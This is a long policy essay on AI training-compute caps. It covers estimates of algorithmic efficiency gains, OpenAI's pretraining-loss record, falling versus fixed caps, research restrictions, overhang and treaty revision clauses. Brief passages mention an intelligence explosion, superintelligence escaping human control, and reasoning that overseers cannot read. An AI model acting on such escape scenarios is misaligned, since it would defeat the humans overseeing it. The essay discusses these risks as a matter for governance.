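Some techniques help networks of every size. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range. It sped up the much smaller networks of 2016, and developers still use it.

AI companies' private estimates have the same problem. Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold gains a year and guesses how a company would calculate them. In an invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Using its scaling curves, it estimates that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, and reports a 3.3-fold gain. But if it had tried the 2026 algorithms at the old size of 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 algorithms might have matched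 them with 2.5 × 10^25, which is only a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson expects the real bias to be small, because companies probably compare algorithms every few months, before compute has grown much. The bias would be much larger in a study that compares today's models with those of ten years ago.

### Better data or better models

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated two sources of progress that Ho and colleagues could not. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published method for building a model and a public collection of training text. They then trained many combinations, such as an old method on new text, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Over the six years, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. The two kinds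 of gain were mostly independent of each other, so multiplying them is reasonable:

12 × 3.7 ≈ 44, and 44^(1/6) ≈ 1.9

A g of 1.9 agrees well with the slow progress that Gundlach and colleagues found in small models. But Patel and Han doubt that their split would hold in large ones. Small models gain a lot from carefully chosen text because they have little capacity. A large model can absorb text of mixed quality, and strict filtering may leave so little text that it has to train on the same pages dozens of times. Improvements to the models may also be worth more than 3.7-fold, since much of that research went into keeping very large runs from failing, which a test at 10^19 FLOP does not measure.

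### Catching up costs less than leading

The much faster rate of 60-fold a year comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from post-training. MIRI had announced that this analysis was coming a month earlier, when it explained its cap.

The method uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and an index that averages ten benchmarks.

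1. Choose a score on the index, such as 20.
2. List the models that reached it with less compute than any model before them. For a score of 20, there were eight between March 2023 and July 2025.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of their training compute over time. For a score of 20, the compute needed fell 8.6-fold a year.
4. Repeat for other scores and combine the results.

The median across all the scores is about 16-fold a year. The headline figure of 60-fold, rounded from 57-fold, comes from a weighted average of the logarithms, with weights that MIRI chose by judgement.

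The 60-fold figure depends heavily on one score. The individual rates range from 2.1-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The highest is for a score of 45 and comes from six models released within seven months, beginning with Grok-3. A line fitted over so short a period can be very steep by chance. Without that score, the weighted average falls from 57-fold to about 25-fold. The median, 16-fold, barely depends on any single score, so it is the better summary of the data.

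A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that Grok-3 and Llama 3.1 405B drove the result, since both are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient training. When MIRI removed both models, the weighted average was 44-fold and the median was still 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the claim. Other objections still stand. Newer models may score well because their developers tuned them for popular benchmarks or because test questions leaked into their training data. Many newer models also reason at length before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to inference. All of these would make the measured rate too high. Leaving out closed models whose training compute is unknown could bias it in either direction.

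MIRI expected the compute needed for a given benchmark score to fall about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 percent chance of a reduction between 2-fold and 200-fold. The commenter based a rival forecast on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 65.9 in September 2025. The commenter expected that by September 2026 a model would be able to score 65 with around 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 13-fold reduction. MIRI and the commenter thus largely agreed that the compute needed for a given score was falling by much more than threefold a year.

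This is consistent with the older estimates, because MIRI measured the compute needed to catch up with something that already exists. Latecomers can distil a stronger model, which earlier developers could not, and they know from the start that the goal is achievable. Progress at the frontier, where better algorithms improve the best models with compute held fixed, is much harder to measure because it depends on what last year's methods would have achieved with this year's compute.

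Someone drafting a cap may need both rates. The catch-up rate shows how soon many developers could build a model like today's best under a low cap, and the frontier rate shows how far the strongest developer could surpass today's best under a high cap. Forecasting the frontier rate from the catch-up rate is risky because developers who are catching up can distil a stronger existing model, which the leading developer doesn't have.

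At least one benchmark-based estimate is close to the old figure. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. This task length rose with training compute in nearly the same way within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, although the two families use different algorithms. The paper combines this pattern with a theoretical model to estimate a rate of about 3.5-fold a year. Two model families, both released in 2024, are limited evidence for a rate of change.

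| Estimate | Period | Evidence | g | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Benchmarks, in runs of 10^19 FLOP | 1.9 | 13 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss, extrapolated to about 10^22 FLOP | 2.1 | 11 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss of about 231 models | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) | 8.4 months |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Models of 2024 | Length of tasks completed | 3.5 | 7 months |
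| MIRI, median | 2023–2025 | Benchmarks, cost of catching up | 16 | 3 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 2023–2025 | Benchmarks, cost of catching up | 57 | 2 months |

The low estimates come from pre-training or small runs, and the high ones come from measuring catch-up on benchmarks. None directly measures how quickly a developer capped at 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP would improve at dangerous tasks, which is what someone drafting a cap would most like to know.

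### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Until November 2026, outsiders could only guess how efficiently the leading companies trained their models. That month OpenAI published "Perplexity and Intelligence", in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity and use the comparison in shared safety standards. He wrote that publishing the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but the need for shared safety measures outweighed this (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

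*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5. The losses were measured before any post-training, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that OpenAI had kept out of the training data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second.

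This is not a value of g. Loss reveals how much effective compute went into a model, and effective compute grows when a developer buys more chips as well as when it finds better algorithms:

growth in effective compute = growth in training compute × g

To find g, an analyst would need the training compute of each model and the rate at which loss falls with compute when algorithms stay the same. Under a scaling law, loss falls roughly in line with the logarithm of effective compute, so a slope seven times as steep means that the yearly growth factor is raised to the seventh power, not that the growth rate is seven times as high. If effective compute had been growing by 40 percent a year, it would now be growing about tenfold a year (1.4^7 ≈ 10.5), counting both added chips and better algorithms.

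Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how much of the acceleration came from algorithms, but added compute was clearly part of it. GPT-5 used less than the 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4.5, while the newspaper figure for GPT-6 Astra is about 9 × 10^26. OpenAI's training compute therefore grew at least 14-fold between August 2025 and September 2026. Under the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos use for fine-tuning, a 14-fold increase would reduce prediction error by about a third (14^−0.15 ≈ 0.67) even without better algorithms. The effect would be smaller if much of GPT-6 Astra's compute went into reinforcement learning, which does not lower pretraining loss.

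The algorithmic part may also have been a one-off. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) notes that the break coincides with a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training during those two years. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the research it had stored up, and then used chips it already had for a series of larger runs. The steep slope would last only until the stored research was used up. gw does not claim to have proved this, but considers it the leading explanation. If AI systems are speeding up the research, the steep slope could continue, and a few months of data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

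The period when loss stayed nearly flat is just as hard to interpret. According to Mowshowitz, loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If g for pre-training had been 3 throughout, OpenAI could have matched GPT-4's loss by the end of that period with about a twentieth of the compute. So either OpenAI cut its pre-training compute by about that much, perhaps to make its models cheaper to run, or its algorithms for this kind of data improved more slowly than the historical baseline.

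Measurement problems are a third possibility. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, which makes loss per token hard to compare before and after the change. This could have hidden some earlier progress, though a change in 2024 would not by itself create a break in 2026. The sample of code is also small. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

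### When loss and benchmarks disagree

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that pretraining loss stayed about the same between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's later reasoning model, while a measure of capability rose from 127 to 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. An analyst who looked only at loss would miss the large improvement in benchmark scores.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic who helped discover scaling laws, published his company's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) values loss as a research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Those are among the abilities that people who propose caps worry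 about most.

Progress on benchmarks also sped up at a different time. The pace of improvement on Epoch AI's index of overall capability roughly doubled in the middle or later part of 2024, more than a year before the break in OpenAI's loss. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), traces the change to OpenAI's models alone and finds a similar doubling for Anthropic's models in late 2025. METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to the use of AI in research, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the same gain from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, a year later. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because a gain from adopting a new training method happens once, whereas AI systems that improve AI research could keep raising g.

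Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This may be because developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. Reasoning models also arrived alongside heavier use of inference compute, so part of the acceleration on other benchmarks reflects computation that a training-compute cap would not count.

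A quoted rate is therefore of little use for setting a cap unless the regulator also knows which ability it refers to, how large the runs were, and how inference was treated. The rate could be 2 for predicting text and 20 for hacking into computers, and a regulator who had measured only the rate for predicting text would not notice the difference.

### How far efficiency could go

Humans show that much more efficient learning is possible. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, a think tank that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes 10^24 FLOP, the same as MIRI's cap. One H100 running at its rated speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s would take about 30 years to do that much computation.

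Forethought extrapolated from earlier GPT models and assumed that GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP to train. If each of its computations were as useful as one in a brain, GPT-6 would be five orders of magnitude (100,000 times) less efficient than a person. Algorithms could also become more efficient than the brain, because people spend only a small part of their lives on focused study, much of what they learn from is poor material, and evolution had to design a brain that would fit inside a skull and run on food. Forethought adds another four to ten orders of magnitude for reasons like these, for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

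Training the real GPT-6 Astra took about 9 × 10^26 FLOP, a hundredth of what Forethought had assumed. By this measure, it is about 900 times less efficient than a human lifetime, or three orders of magnitude instead of five. If the rest of Forethought's argument is unchanged, the estimate of the remaining room for efficiency gains becomes 7 to 13 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 10.

Even the corrected figure is very uncertain. Forethought acknowledges that computations in chips and brains may not be equally useful. GPT-6 Astra also knows far more facts than any person, though it learns each of them from far more examples. The comparison leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. If evolution counts as a kind of pre-training, 10^24 FLOP is the compute used to fine-tune a person. The brain shows only that an efficient method exists, while experiments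 by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the methods researchers have found so far deliver much of their benefit only in large runs.

The comparison shows that no known physical limit would stop efficiency gains soon. At a constant g of 3, an improvement of ten orders of magnitude would take about 21 years, and at MIRI's expected rate of 20 it would take less than eight. Forethought notes that diminishing returns could slow progress long before any such limit.

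## Whether the cap should fall, stay fixed or rise

As long as algorithms keep improving, a fixed number of FLOP can train a more capable model every year. A government that wants to hold capability constant can lower the cap to match, or it can leave the cap fixed and restrict the research behind the improvements. A government willing to let capability grow slowly can raise the cap on a schedule.

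### The arithmetic of a falling cap

The compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, so a cap that is meant to keep that capability out must fall at the same rate:

cap(t) = cap(0) / g^t

Starting from 10^26 FLOP, the formula gives these caps:

| g | After one year | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^23 |
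| 10 | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^21 |
| 16 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 9.5 × 10^19 |

The largest legal run at the start would need 100,000 H100s for 29 days. Five years later, it would need about 410 H100s if g is 3, or one if g is 10.

After t years, a fixed cap permits training a model that would have taken cap × g^t FLOP at the start. If g is 3, a cap of 10^25 FLOP permits after three years what originally took 10^25 × 3^3 = 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 27 times the cap, more than the estimated 15 times used to train Claude Opus 4.

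A schedule works only if it uses the right g. When it does not, the effective compute that the law permits changes by a factor of

(actual g / scheduled g)^t

Suppose a treaty divides its cap by three each year while efficiency improves tenfold a year. After five years, developers can legally use about 410 times as much effective compute as at the start. If efficiency only doubles each year, they can use about an eighth as much as at the start, so the treaty bans models weaker than those it was meant to allow.

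### The case for lowering the number

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed a falling cap in TIME on 29 March 2023. He called for a worldwide ceiling on training compute, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted governments to "move it downward over the coming years" as training algorithms became more efficient. He did not specify the initial ceiling or how quickly it should fall.

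Yudkowsky thought that making superintelligence safe could easily take 30 years. The formula cannot keep lowering the cap at the historical rate for that long. At a g of 3, the cap would fall by 14 orders of magnitude, from 10^26 to about 5 × 10^11 FLOP, which one H100 performs in about a millisecond. Even Forethought's generous estimate of the efficiency gains still possible is smaller than that. Progress would therefore have to slow at some point, and the cap could then stop falling, but governments would probably have lost the ability to enforce it long before then.

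Miotti adopted the same principle later that year. The cap would start at 10^24, and the international laboratory MAGIC would keep updating it because new techniques make systems more powerful at a given level of compute. In a sample commitment for the UK's summit, governments would promise to revise the limit as the technology advanced. Miotti's paper reverses the risks of setting the cap wrongly, warning that a cap set too low could let someone build human-level AI and that one set too high would delay safe work. Once the two are swapped, the argument makes sense and favours cutting early. MIRI's agreement also allows its thresholds to change. None of these proposals commits governments to a particular g, so the size of the cuts would be decided later.

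Lowering the cap has an advantage over the alternatives because nobody has to decide which research is dangerous, and scientists can study, teach and publish what they like. It also offsets efficiency gains from every source at once, including better data and secret methods, provided that the regulator can measure their combined effect.

The drawback of a falling cap is that the law applies to more people every year. If the cap starts at 10^26 and falls by a factor of 3 each year (g = 3), it passes 10^25 after about two years and 10^24 after about four. A rule that at first applied to a handful of companies would then apply to every developer of a mid-sized language model. Large companies would still own their chips and could break the law much faster. After five years, a cluster of 100,000 H100s that once needed 29 days to reach the cap would reach it in less than three hours.

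### Holding algorithms still instead

Permitted capability depends on the cap multiplied by g^t, so a government can also hold capability steady by keeping g close to 1. Scher and colleagues at MIRI take this approach. Their draft keeps the cap at 10^24 FLOP unless the member countries change it, and restricts research that would let developers get more capability from each FLOP.

g has to be very close to 1. At a g of 1.1, permitted effective compute grows 2.6-fold in ten years and 17-fold in thirty. At 1.5, it grows 58-fold in ten years. Closing the 500-fold gap between MIRI's cap and Grok 4 would take about 65 years at the lower rate and 15 at the higher one.

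The draft restricts four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways of spreading training over many sites, outside monitored facilities, or of evading the compute thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A division of the agreement's technical body would classify each restricted topic as prohibited or controlled. Controlled work could continue if the government monitored it and the division could review it. Nobody could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited work. The commentary extends the restrictions to algorithms for inference, although the draft's definition of frontier methods leaves out prompting and anything else that does not change a model's parameters. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate models or robots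 for specific tasks, would stay unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but argue that a cap fails without it. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, so does the size of the smallest cluster that inspectors must watch, until ordinary home computers become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. A steady decline would at least give warning, but a single invention might lower the requirement without warning. They cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A method outside deep learning might need so little compute that a FLOP cap would never apply to it.

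Stopping algorithmic progress would also help regulators decide where to set the cap. MIRI notes that scaling laws might support some solid predictions if a halt had clearly stopped algorithms and data from improving. A regulator could then raise or lower the cap based on evidence instead of guessing.

#### Whether anyone could enforce the research limits

Each country would need an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. The United States and China would interview people who used to do restricted research, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could claim asylum. Elsewhere, MIRI describes a milder version that restricts the publication of the most dangerous efficiency gains and steers key researchers towards safer work.

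The case for feasibility is that few people are critical to frontier development. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. A large secret project would still need many chips and people, so intelligence agencies would probably notice it. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers using ordinary hardware to work on a different approach to AI might escape notice.

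Counting people also becomes less useful as AI systems do more of the research. MIRI acknowledged in 2025 that its restrictions would be harder to verify if the ability to do AI research spread widely. A year later, Intology's Locus system was better than professional engineers at tuning a small open-weight model. An inspector can interview a researcher but would have to search computer logs to find out what the researcher's software had tried.

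The restrictions must cover data as well as algorithms. In Patel and Han's small-scale experiments, better data alone gave a g of about 1.5, and better models alone gave about 1.24. A ban that covered only model design would leave most of that progress unrestricted. The draft does restrict data curation and generation, but a company that cleans up its document archive for ordinary business reasons may produce better training data without appearing to do AI research.

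A compute limit might itself slow the research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as a result of companies' investment in compute, since researchers need chips to test ideas. In the model, the length of the tasks that AI can complete grows in proportion to compute. If the model is right, a government that limited the world's total research compute would lower g without banning any topic. A training-compute cap alone would not do this, because a developer could still run thousands of experiments below it. The cap might even raise g for a while by making efficient methods the only legal way to build a better model. The model also assumes that software cannot improve itself in a runaway without more hardware, so it is not evidence against that risk.

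#### Freedom of research

A ban on teaching and publishing is a serious restriction even if it works. American law already restricts information about nuclear weapons in a similar way. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, such information is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private laboratory. Scher and colleagues cite this rule as a precedent but note that its constitutionality remains unresolved. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Until 1996 the United States also controlled cryptography exports as munitions, which held back private use of a technology that now protects ordinary banking.

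Machine learning is a broader subject than nuclear weapons design. A better method of training protein models may also improve chatbots, and its inventor may not know this when the work begins. Scientists have sometimes accepted limits voluntarily, as biologists did after the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, but they restricted particular experiments that they themselves considered hazardous.

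Scher and colleagues answer the wider worry about state power by comparing it with the present course, on which one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That reply depends on superintelligence being near and its makers being able to control it. A more modest defence is that restricting researchers means watching some tens of thousands of specialists, while a government unwilling to do so would eventually have to monitor everyone with a powerful computer, a much larger part of the population.

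Research limits probably reduce g without bringing it to 1. MIRI's draft partly allows for this, because officials could use monitored runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to see how much progress continued and lower the thresholds in response. On that reading, cuts would still be needed, but the restrictions would make them smaller and less frequent.

### A cap that rises a little every day

Davidad's 2023 plan would instead raise two compute thresholds slightly every calendar day, on a published schedule. Inspectors would have to oversee any training run above the lower threshold, and runs above the higher one would be forbidden by default. Davidad wanted to avoid the shock of a pause that ends all at once, when developers would suddenly start much larger runs.

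The thresholds would also move down whenever someone found a way to use compute more efficiently. A neutral international board of experts would vote on each reduction through a fast but formal procedure. The same board could permit a training run above the prohibited level if a supermajority found the run's safety case convincing and every party to the rules agreed.

Davidad did not propose a daily rate. An increase of 0.1 percent a day would raise the cap by 44 percent a year. If efficiency tripled in the same year and the board cut the cap threefold, the cap in FLOP would end the year at 1.44 / 3, or about half, of its starting level. The legal limit on effective compute would still have grown by 44 percent, much more slowly than frontier training compute has grown since 2020.

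A cap that rose on a schedule would let society get stronger AI in small steps, with time to notice problems between them. Companies would also know roughly what they could build next year, which might make them less inclined to fight the law or to start one last very large training run before it took effect.

The plan is biased toward a higher cap, though, because increases happen automatically, while each reduction needs a discovery that the board can see and enough votes to act on it. A company that finds a more efficient method has a strong reason to keep it secret. Much progress also comes from gradual improvements to data that no one would call a discovery. If the board missed half of a threefold efficiency gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, it would cut the cap by a factor of 1.7 instead of 3, and permitted effective compute would grow about 2.5-fold that year instead of 1.44-fold.

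A fixed schedule is also a poor guide to when raising the cap is safe. MIRI's agreement would lift its restrictions only when the dangers had receded, for example after researchers had spent years solving alignment problems and agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence. Davidad's cap would keep rising even without such progress, unless inspectors intervened in individual runs.

### Stored-up chips and ideas

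Davidad's worry about a sudden end to a pause is known as the overhang argument, and critics use it against caps in general. While a cap is in force, companies may keep buying chips and researchers may keep finding better methods. If the cap then disappears, developers can use all of those chips and methods at once. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* measures the effect by how many orders of magnitude more compute developers could use in a training run if they wanted to and the law allowed it.

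The size of the jump in effective compute when a cap ends depends on what growth the cap has prevented. Suppose efficiency triples each year and the compute available for the largest run doubles. Without a law, effective compute would then grow sixfold a year, or about 7,800-fold in five years. Each policy below starts at the level developers have already reached and ends abruptly after five years. The last row also assumes that governments stop the supply of training compute from growing.

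| Policy | Growth in permitted effective compute | Jump when the cap ends |
|---|---|---|
| Falling cap, matched to g | None | 7,800-fold |
| Davidad's schedule at 0.1 percent a day, with full reductions | 6.2-fold | 1,250-fold |
| Fixed cap, research free | 243-fold | 32-fold |
| Fixed cap, algorithms frozen | None | 32-fold |
| Fixed cap, algorithms and chips frozen | None | None |

In each of the first three rows, the growth the law permits multiplied by the jump at the end is about 7,800, so these policies affect only how much progress comes early and how much comes late. A cap that leaves no overhang has therefore not delayed any progress, unless it comes with limits on chips and research. The frozen rows also assume that nobody has hidden better algorithms in the meantime.

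#### Whether the jump would really happen

*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* considers a worldwide five-year ban that ends completely, after which developers could use five years of better hardware at once. It finds no examples of this pattern in other technologies. A commenter on AI Impacts' blog replied that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause, while AI may be limited by compute, which would keep getting cheaper. That difference seems real, because companies would still buy chips to run their existing models for customers and could later use many of those chips for training.

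Construction times would slow a rebound for any developer that did not already own the chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives Meta's planned Hyperion cluster a lead time of four to five years and estimates about two years for a major upgrade to a chip factory. If nobody built large data centres during a pause, developers could not start a run a thousand times larger immediately after it ended, but they could start one quite soon if companies had built such centres for customers in the meantime.

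Progress may also catch up only partly. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* suggested that after a slowdown, powerful AI would still arrive later than it otherwise would have, but the final, most dangerous period of development would be shorter. The delay is worth having if safety researchers can make good use of the extra years, but if they can learn what they need only by studying nearly superhuman systems, the cap leaves them less time to do so.

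#### The warning about dry tinder

AI Futures Project's recent *AI 2040* shows how large an overhang could become. It describes Plan A, a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The deal would slow software progress while companies kept building data centres, and total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares the accumulating chips to fuel around a fire.

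The danger is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems. Forethought adopts the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes the explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would otherwise have taken a year would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. Companies would also have published algorithms that the governing consortium considered too dangerous to use, so a country that broke the deal could adopt all of them immediately. Each side would be tempted to act first because it could lose everything by acting second.

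According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, one principle of Plan A is that the parties destroy any compute built after the deal if the deal breaks down. The plan aims to do this before either side can use that compute outside the deal's limits. The United States would put most of its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. American chips would stop working unless China kept sending them encrypted messages, and Chinese chips would depend on messages from the United States in the same way.

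Forethought doubts that governments would destroy a violator's data centres. They might take days to detect a violation, by which time the violator could have copied its models and algorithms elsewhere. A country that attacked would have to expect to lose its own data centres in return, just as it fell behind in a race. To stop the violator from rebuilding, the attacker would also have to destroy chip factories and much of an increasingly automated industry.

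Forethought leans towards the reverse policy of stopping chip production and letting software improve slowly. If that goes badly, governments can still add hardware later, but they will find it hard to give up a vast stock of chips once they have allowed it. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and capability gained through software may be harder to oversee. For example, a larger model that reasons in readable text is probably safer than a smaller one that reasons in numbers no person can follow.

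On paper, MIRI's draft allows its council to limit yearly chip production to replacements and modest growth, and it restricts research on algorithms and more efficient chips. Existing chips would remain, so a country that left the agreement could still attempt a large run, but the overhang would grow less than it would without these limits. If a falling cap comes without a limit on chips, its collapse becomes more dangerous each year it holds, so its advocates have to explain how it will last.

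Forethought thinks how much this objection matters depends on how dangerous the present course is. If someone thinks that course is 99 percent likely to end in extinction, a faster explosion after a failed deal adds little to the danger. But if they put the danger at 10 percent, partly because a shortage of compute might prevent an explosion altogether, a huge stock of idle chips could make things much worse.

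### Which capability, and how much risk

A falling cap is meant to hold capability constant, but models have many capabilities, and training efficiency improves at a different rate for each. Suppose efficiency grows each year by a factor of 2 for predicting text, 3 for a general capability index and 20 for breaking into computers. If a regulator lowers the cap threefold a year to match the general index, then after five years the permitted effective compute has fallen to about an eighth of its starting value for predicting text but grown about 13,000-fold for hacking. If the regulator instead lowers the cap twentyfold a year to match hacking, a cap of 10^26 FLOP falls to about 3 × 10^19 over the same period, which one H100 can perform in less than a day. A cap that low would make nearly every language model illegal because some of them could break into computers.

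The rates in this example are invented, but a regulator would face the same choice with real ones. Neither pretraining loss nor benchmark scores measure every ability that matters.

Experts have not settled what a compute threshold should be for. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked 166 experts about 98 statements. They generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold, each with a specific purpose, but were divided on the role of training compute. Drafters of a compute cap can therefore hardly claim that experts agree it should track capability at all.

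Risk could change even if AI capability stayed constant, because the damage a model can do depends partly on the defences around it. If software companies use AI to fix security flaws in their products, a model that could cripple a hospital network this year may be unable to harm it in three years. Vaccines and better screening of DNA orders could similarly reduce some biological threats. The more defences improve, the higher the cap could be without increasing risk.

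Scher and colleagues accept that defences are worth building but do not expect them to be enough. Some technologies favour the attacker, and biological weapons may be one. Even where defenders would eventually win, AI may for a time be able to attack computer systems that nobody has secured yet. Their main concern is a superintelligence, which might invent kinds of attack that no one has prepared for. Better hospital software would be a reason to tolerate models that are more capable at hacking, but not a system that could escape human control.

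Risk can also rise while capability stays constant. If g is 3, a capability that at first requires a training run of 10^26 FLOP, costing $140 million in chip rental, would cost about $600,000 after five years, even if chips become no cheaper. Thousands of organisations could then afford to train a model at the legal limit under a perfectly adjusted falling cap, and some of them would publish the parameters. For dangers that grow with the number of users, such as fraud or amateur attempts at biological weapons, a regulator would have to lower the permitted capability to keep risk constant.

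The right schedule depends on which harm the cap is meant to prevent. Someone who fears only superintelligence could accept a fixed cap while its safety margin lasts. A 100-fold margin lasts about four years if g is 3 and about 20 months if g is 16. If the concern is misuse by small groups, the capability of open-weight models and the strength of defences matter more than the cap's FLOP limit.

### Retraining models already in use

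A falling cap would forbid developers from repeating training runs that were legal when they first did them. If a cap of 10^26 FLOP fell threefold a year, a developer that trained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP on the day the cap took effect could not legally repeat the run five weeks later. Developers have ordinary reasons to repeat a run, such as removing private records, or text that somebody planted to corrupt the model, from the training data.

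In theory, the developer could match the old model by using newer methods and less compute. But the formula is based on everyone having the newest methods. A university that relies on published methods would be limited to weaker models each year, while a company with better secret methods could build stronger ones than the cap was meant to permit. Plan A's requirement that frontier data centres publish their training methods would reduce this unfairness, but it would also give those methods to anyone planning an illegal run.

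Exempting exact repeats of earlier training runs would fit the aim of holding capability constant, since the same code and data should produce roughly the same model. Inspectors would need a trustworthy record of the original run. They would also have to check any changes to the data, because removing private records and adding better training examples may look alike in a very large file.

The effects of a falling cap also depend on how the law counts compute. If MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training also fell threefold a year, it would be about 4 × 10^20 FLOP after five years, which one H100 could perform in 12 days. Under Aguirre's rule, a fine-tuned model's total includes all the compute used for its base model, so once the cap fell below that total, even a small security repair would be illegal. Miotti's draft treaty goes further because it bans possession. If a cap of 10^24 FLOP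 fell threefold a year, a lawful model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP would become illegal to own in less than eight months.

A drafter can avoid the harshest of these results by applying the cap that was in force when training began. Long runs need such a rule anyway, since a cap falling threefold a year drops by about 35 percent during a 145-day run. This rule would give developers a reason to start their largest runs just before each cut, so small, frequent cuts would cause less of a rush than large, occasional ones.

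## Who revises the cap, on what evidence and how quickly

Someone must have the authority to cut the cap if it is to be cut often. The draft treaties allow the cap to change, and several laws that use compute thresholds allow those thresholds to change. They differ on who decides, on what evidence, and how easily one government can block the decision.

### The revision clauses

Under Miotti's treaty, member countries would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. The treaty describes the compute thresholds as "imperfect proxies" that members will have to update as algorithms and even prompting methods improve. The articles on revision contain no voting rule, so members would first have to decide whether a majority could bind the rest.

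An international agency would later take over revising the cap, but the treaty only obliges members to negotiate its creation in good faith. The agency could lift the cap once it had "compelling evidence" that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. Since the agency would also do the research, it would be judging its own work. Any country could apply stricter rules at home, including rules based on test scores, so a government that failed to win a lower cap in Geneva could still lower its own.

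Under MIRI's agreement, the technical body would propose changes to the thresholds, and each member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could veto them. If waiting would pose a security risk, the technical body's Director-General could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Evidence for changes would come partly from tests of new models trained within the agreement's limits. A conference of all members would review the agreement every three years, though Scher and colleagues think that interval may be too long.

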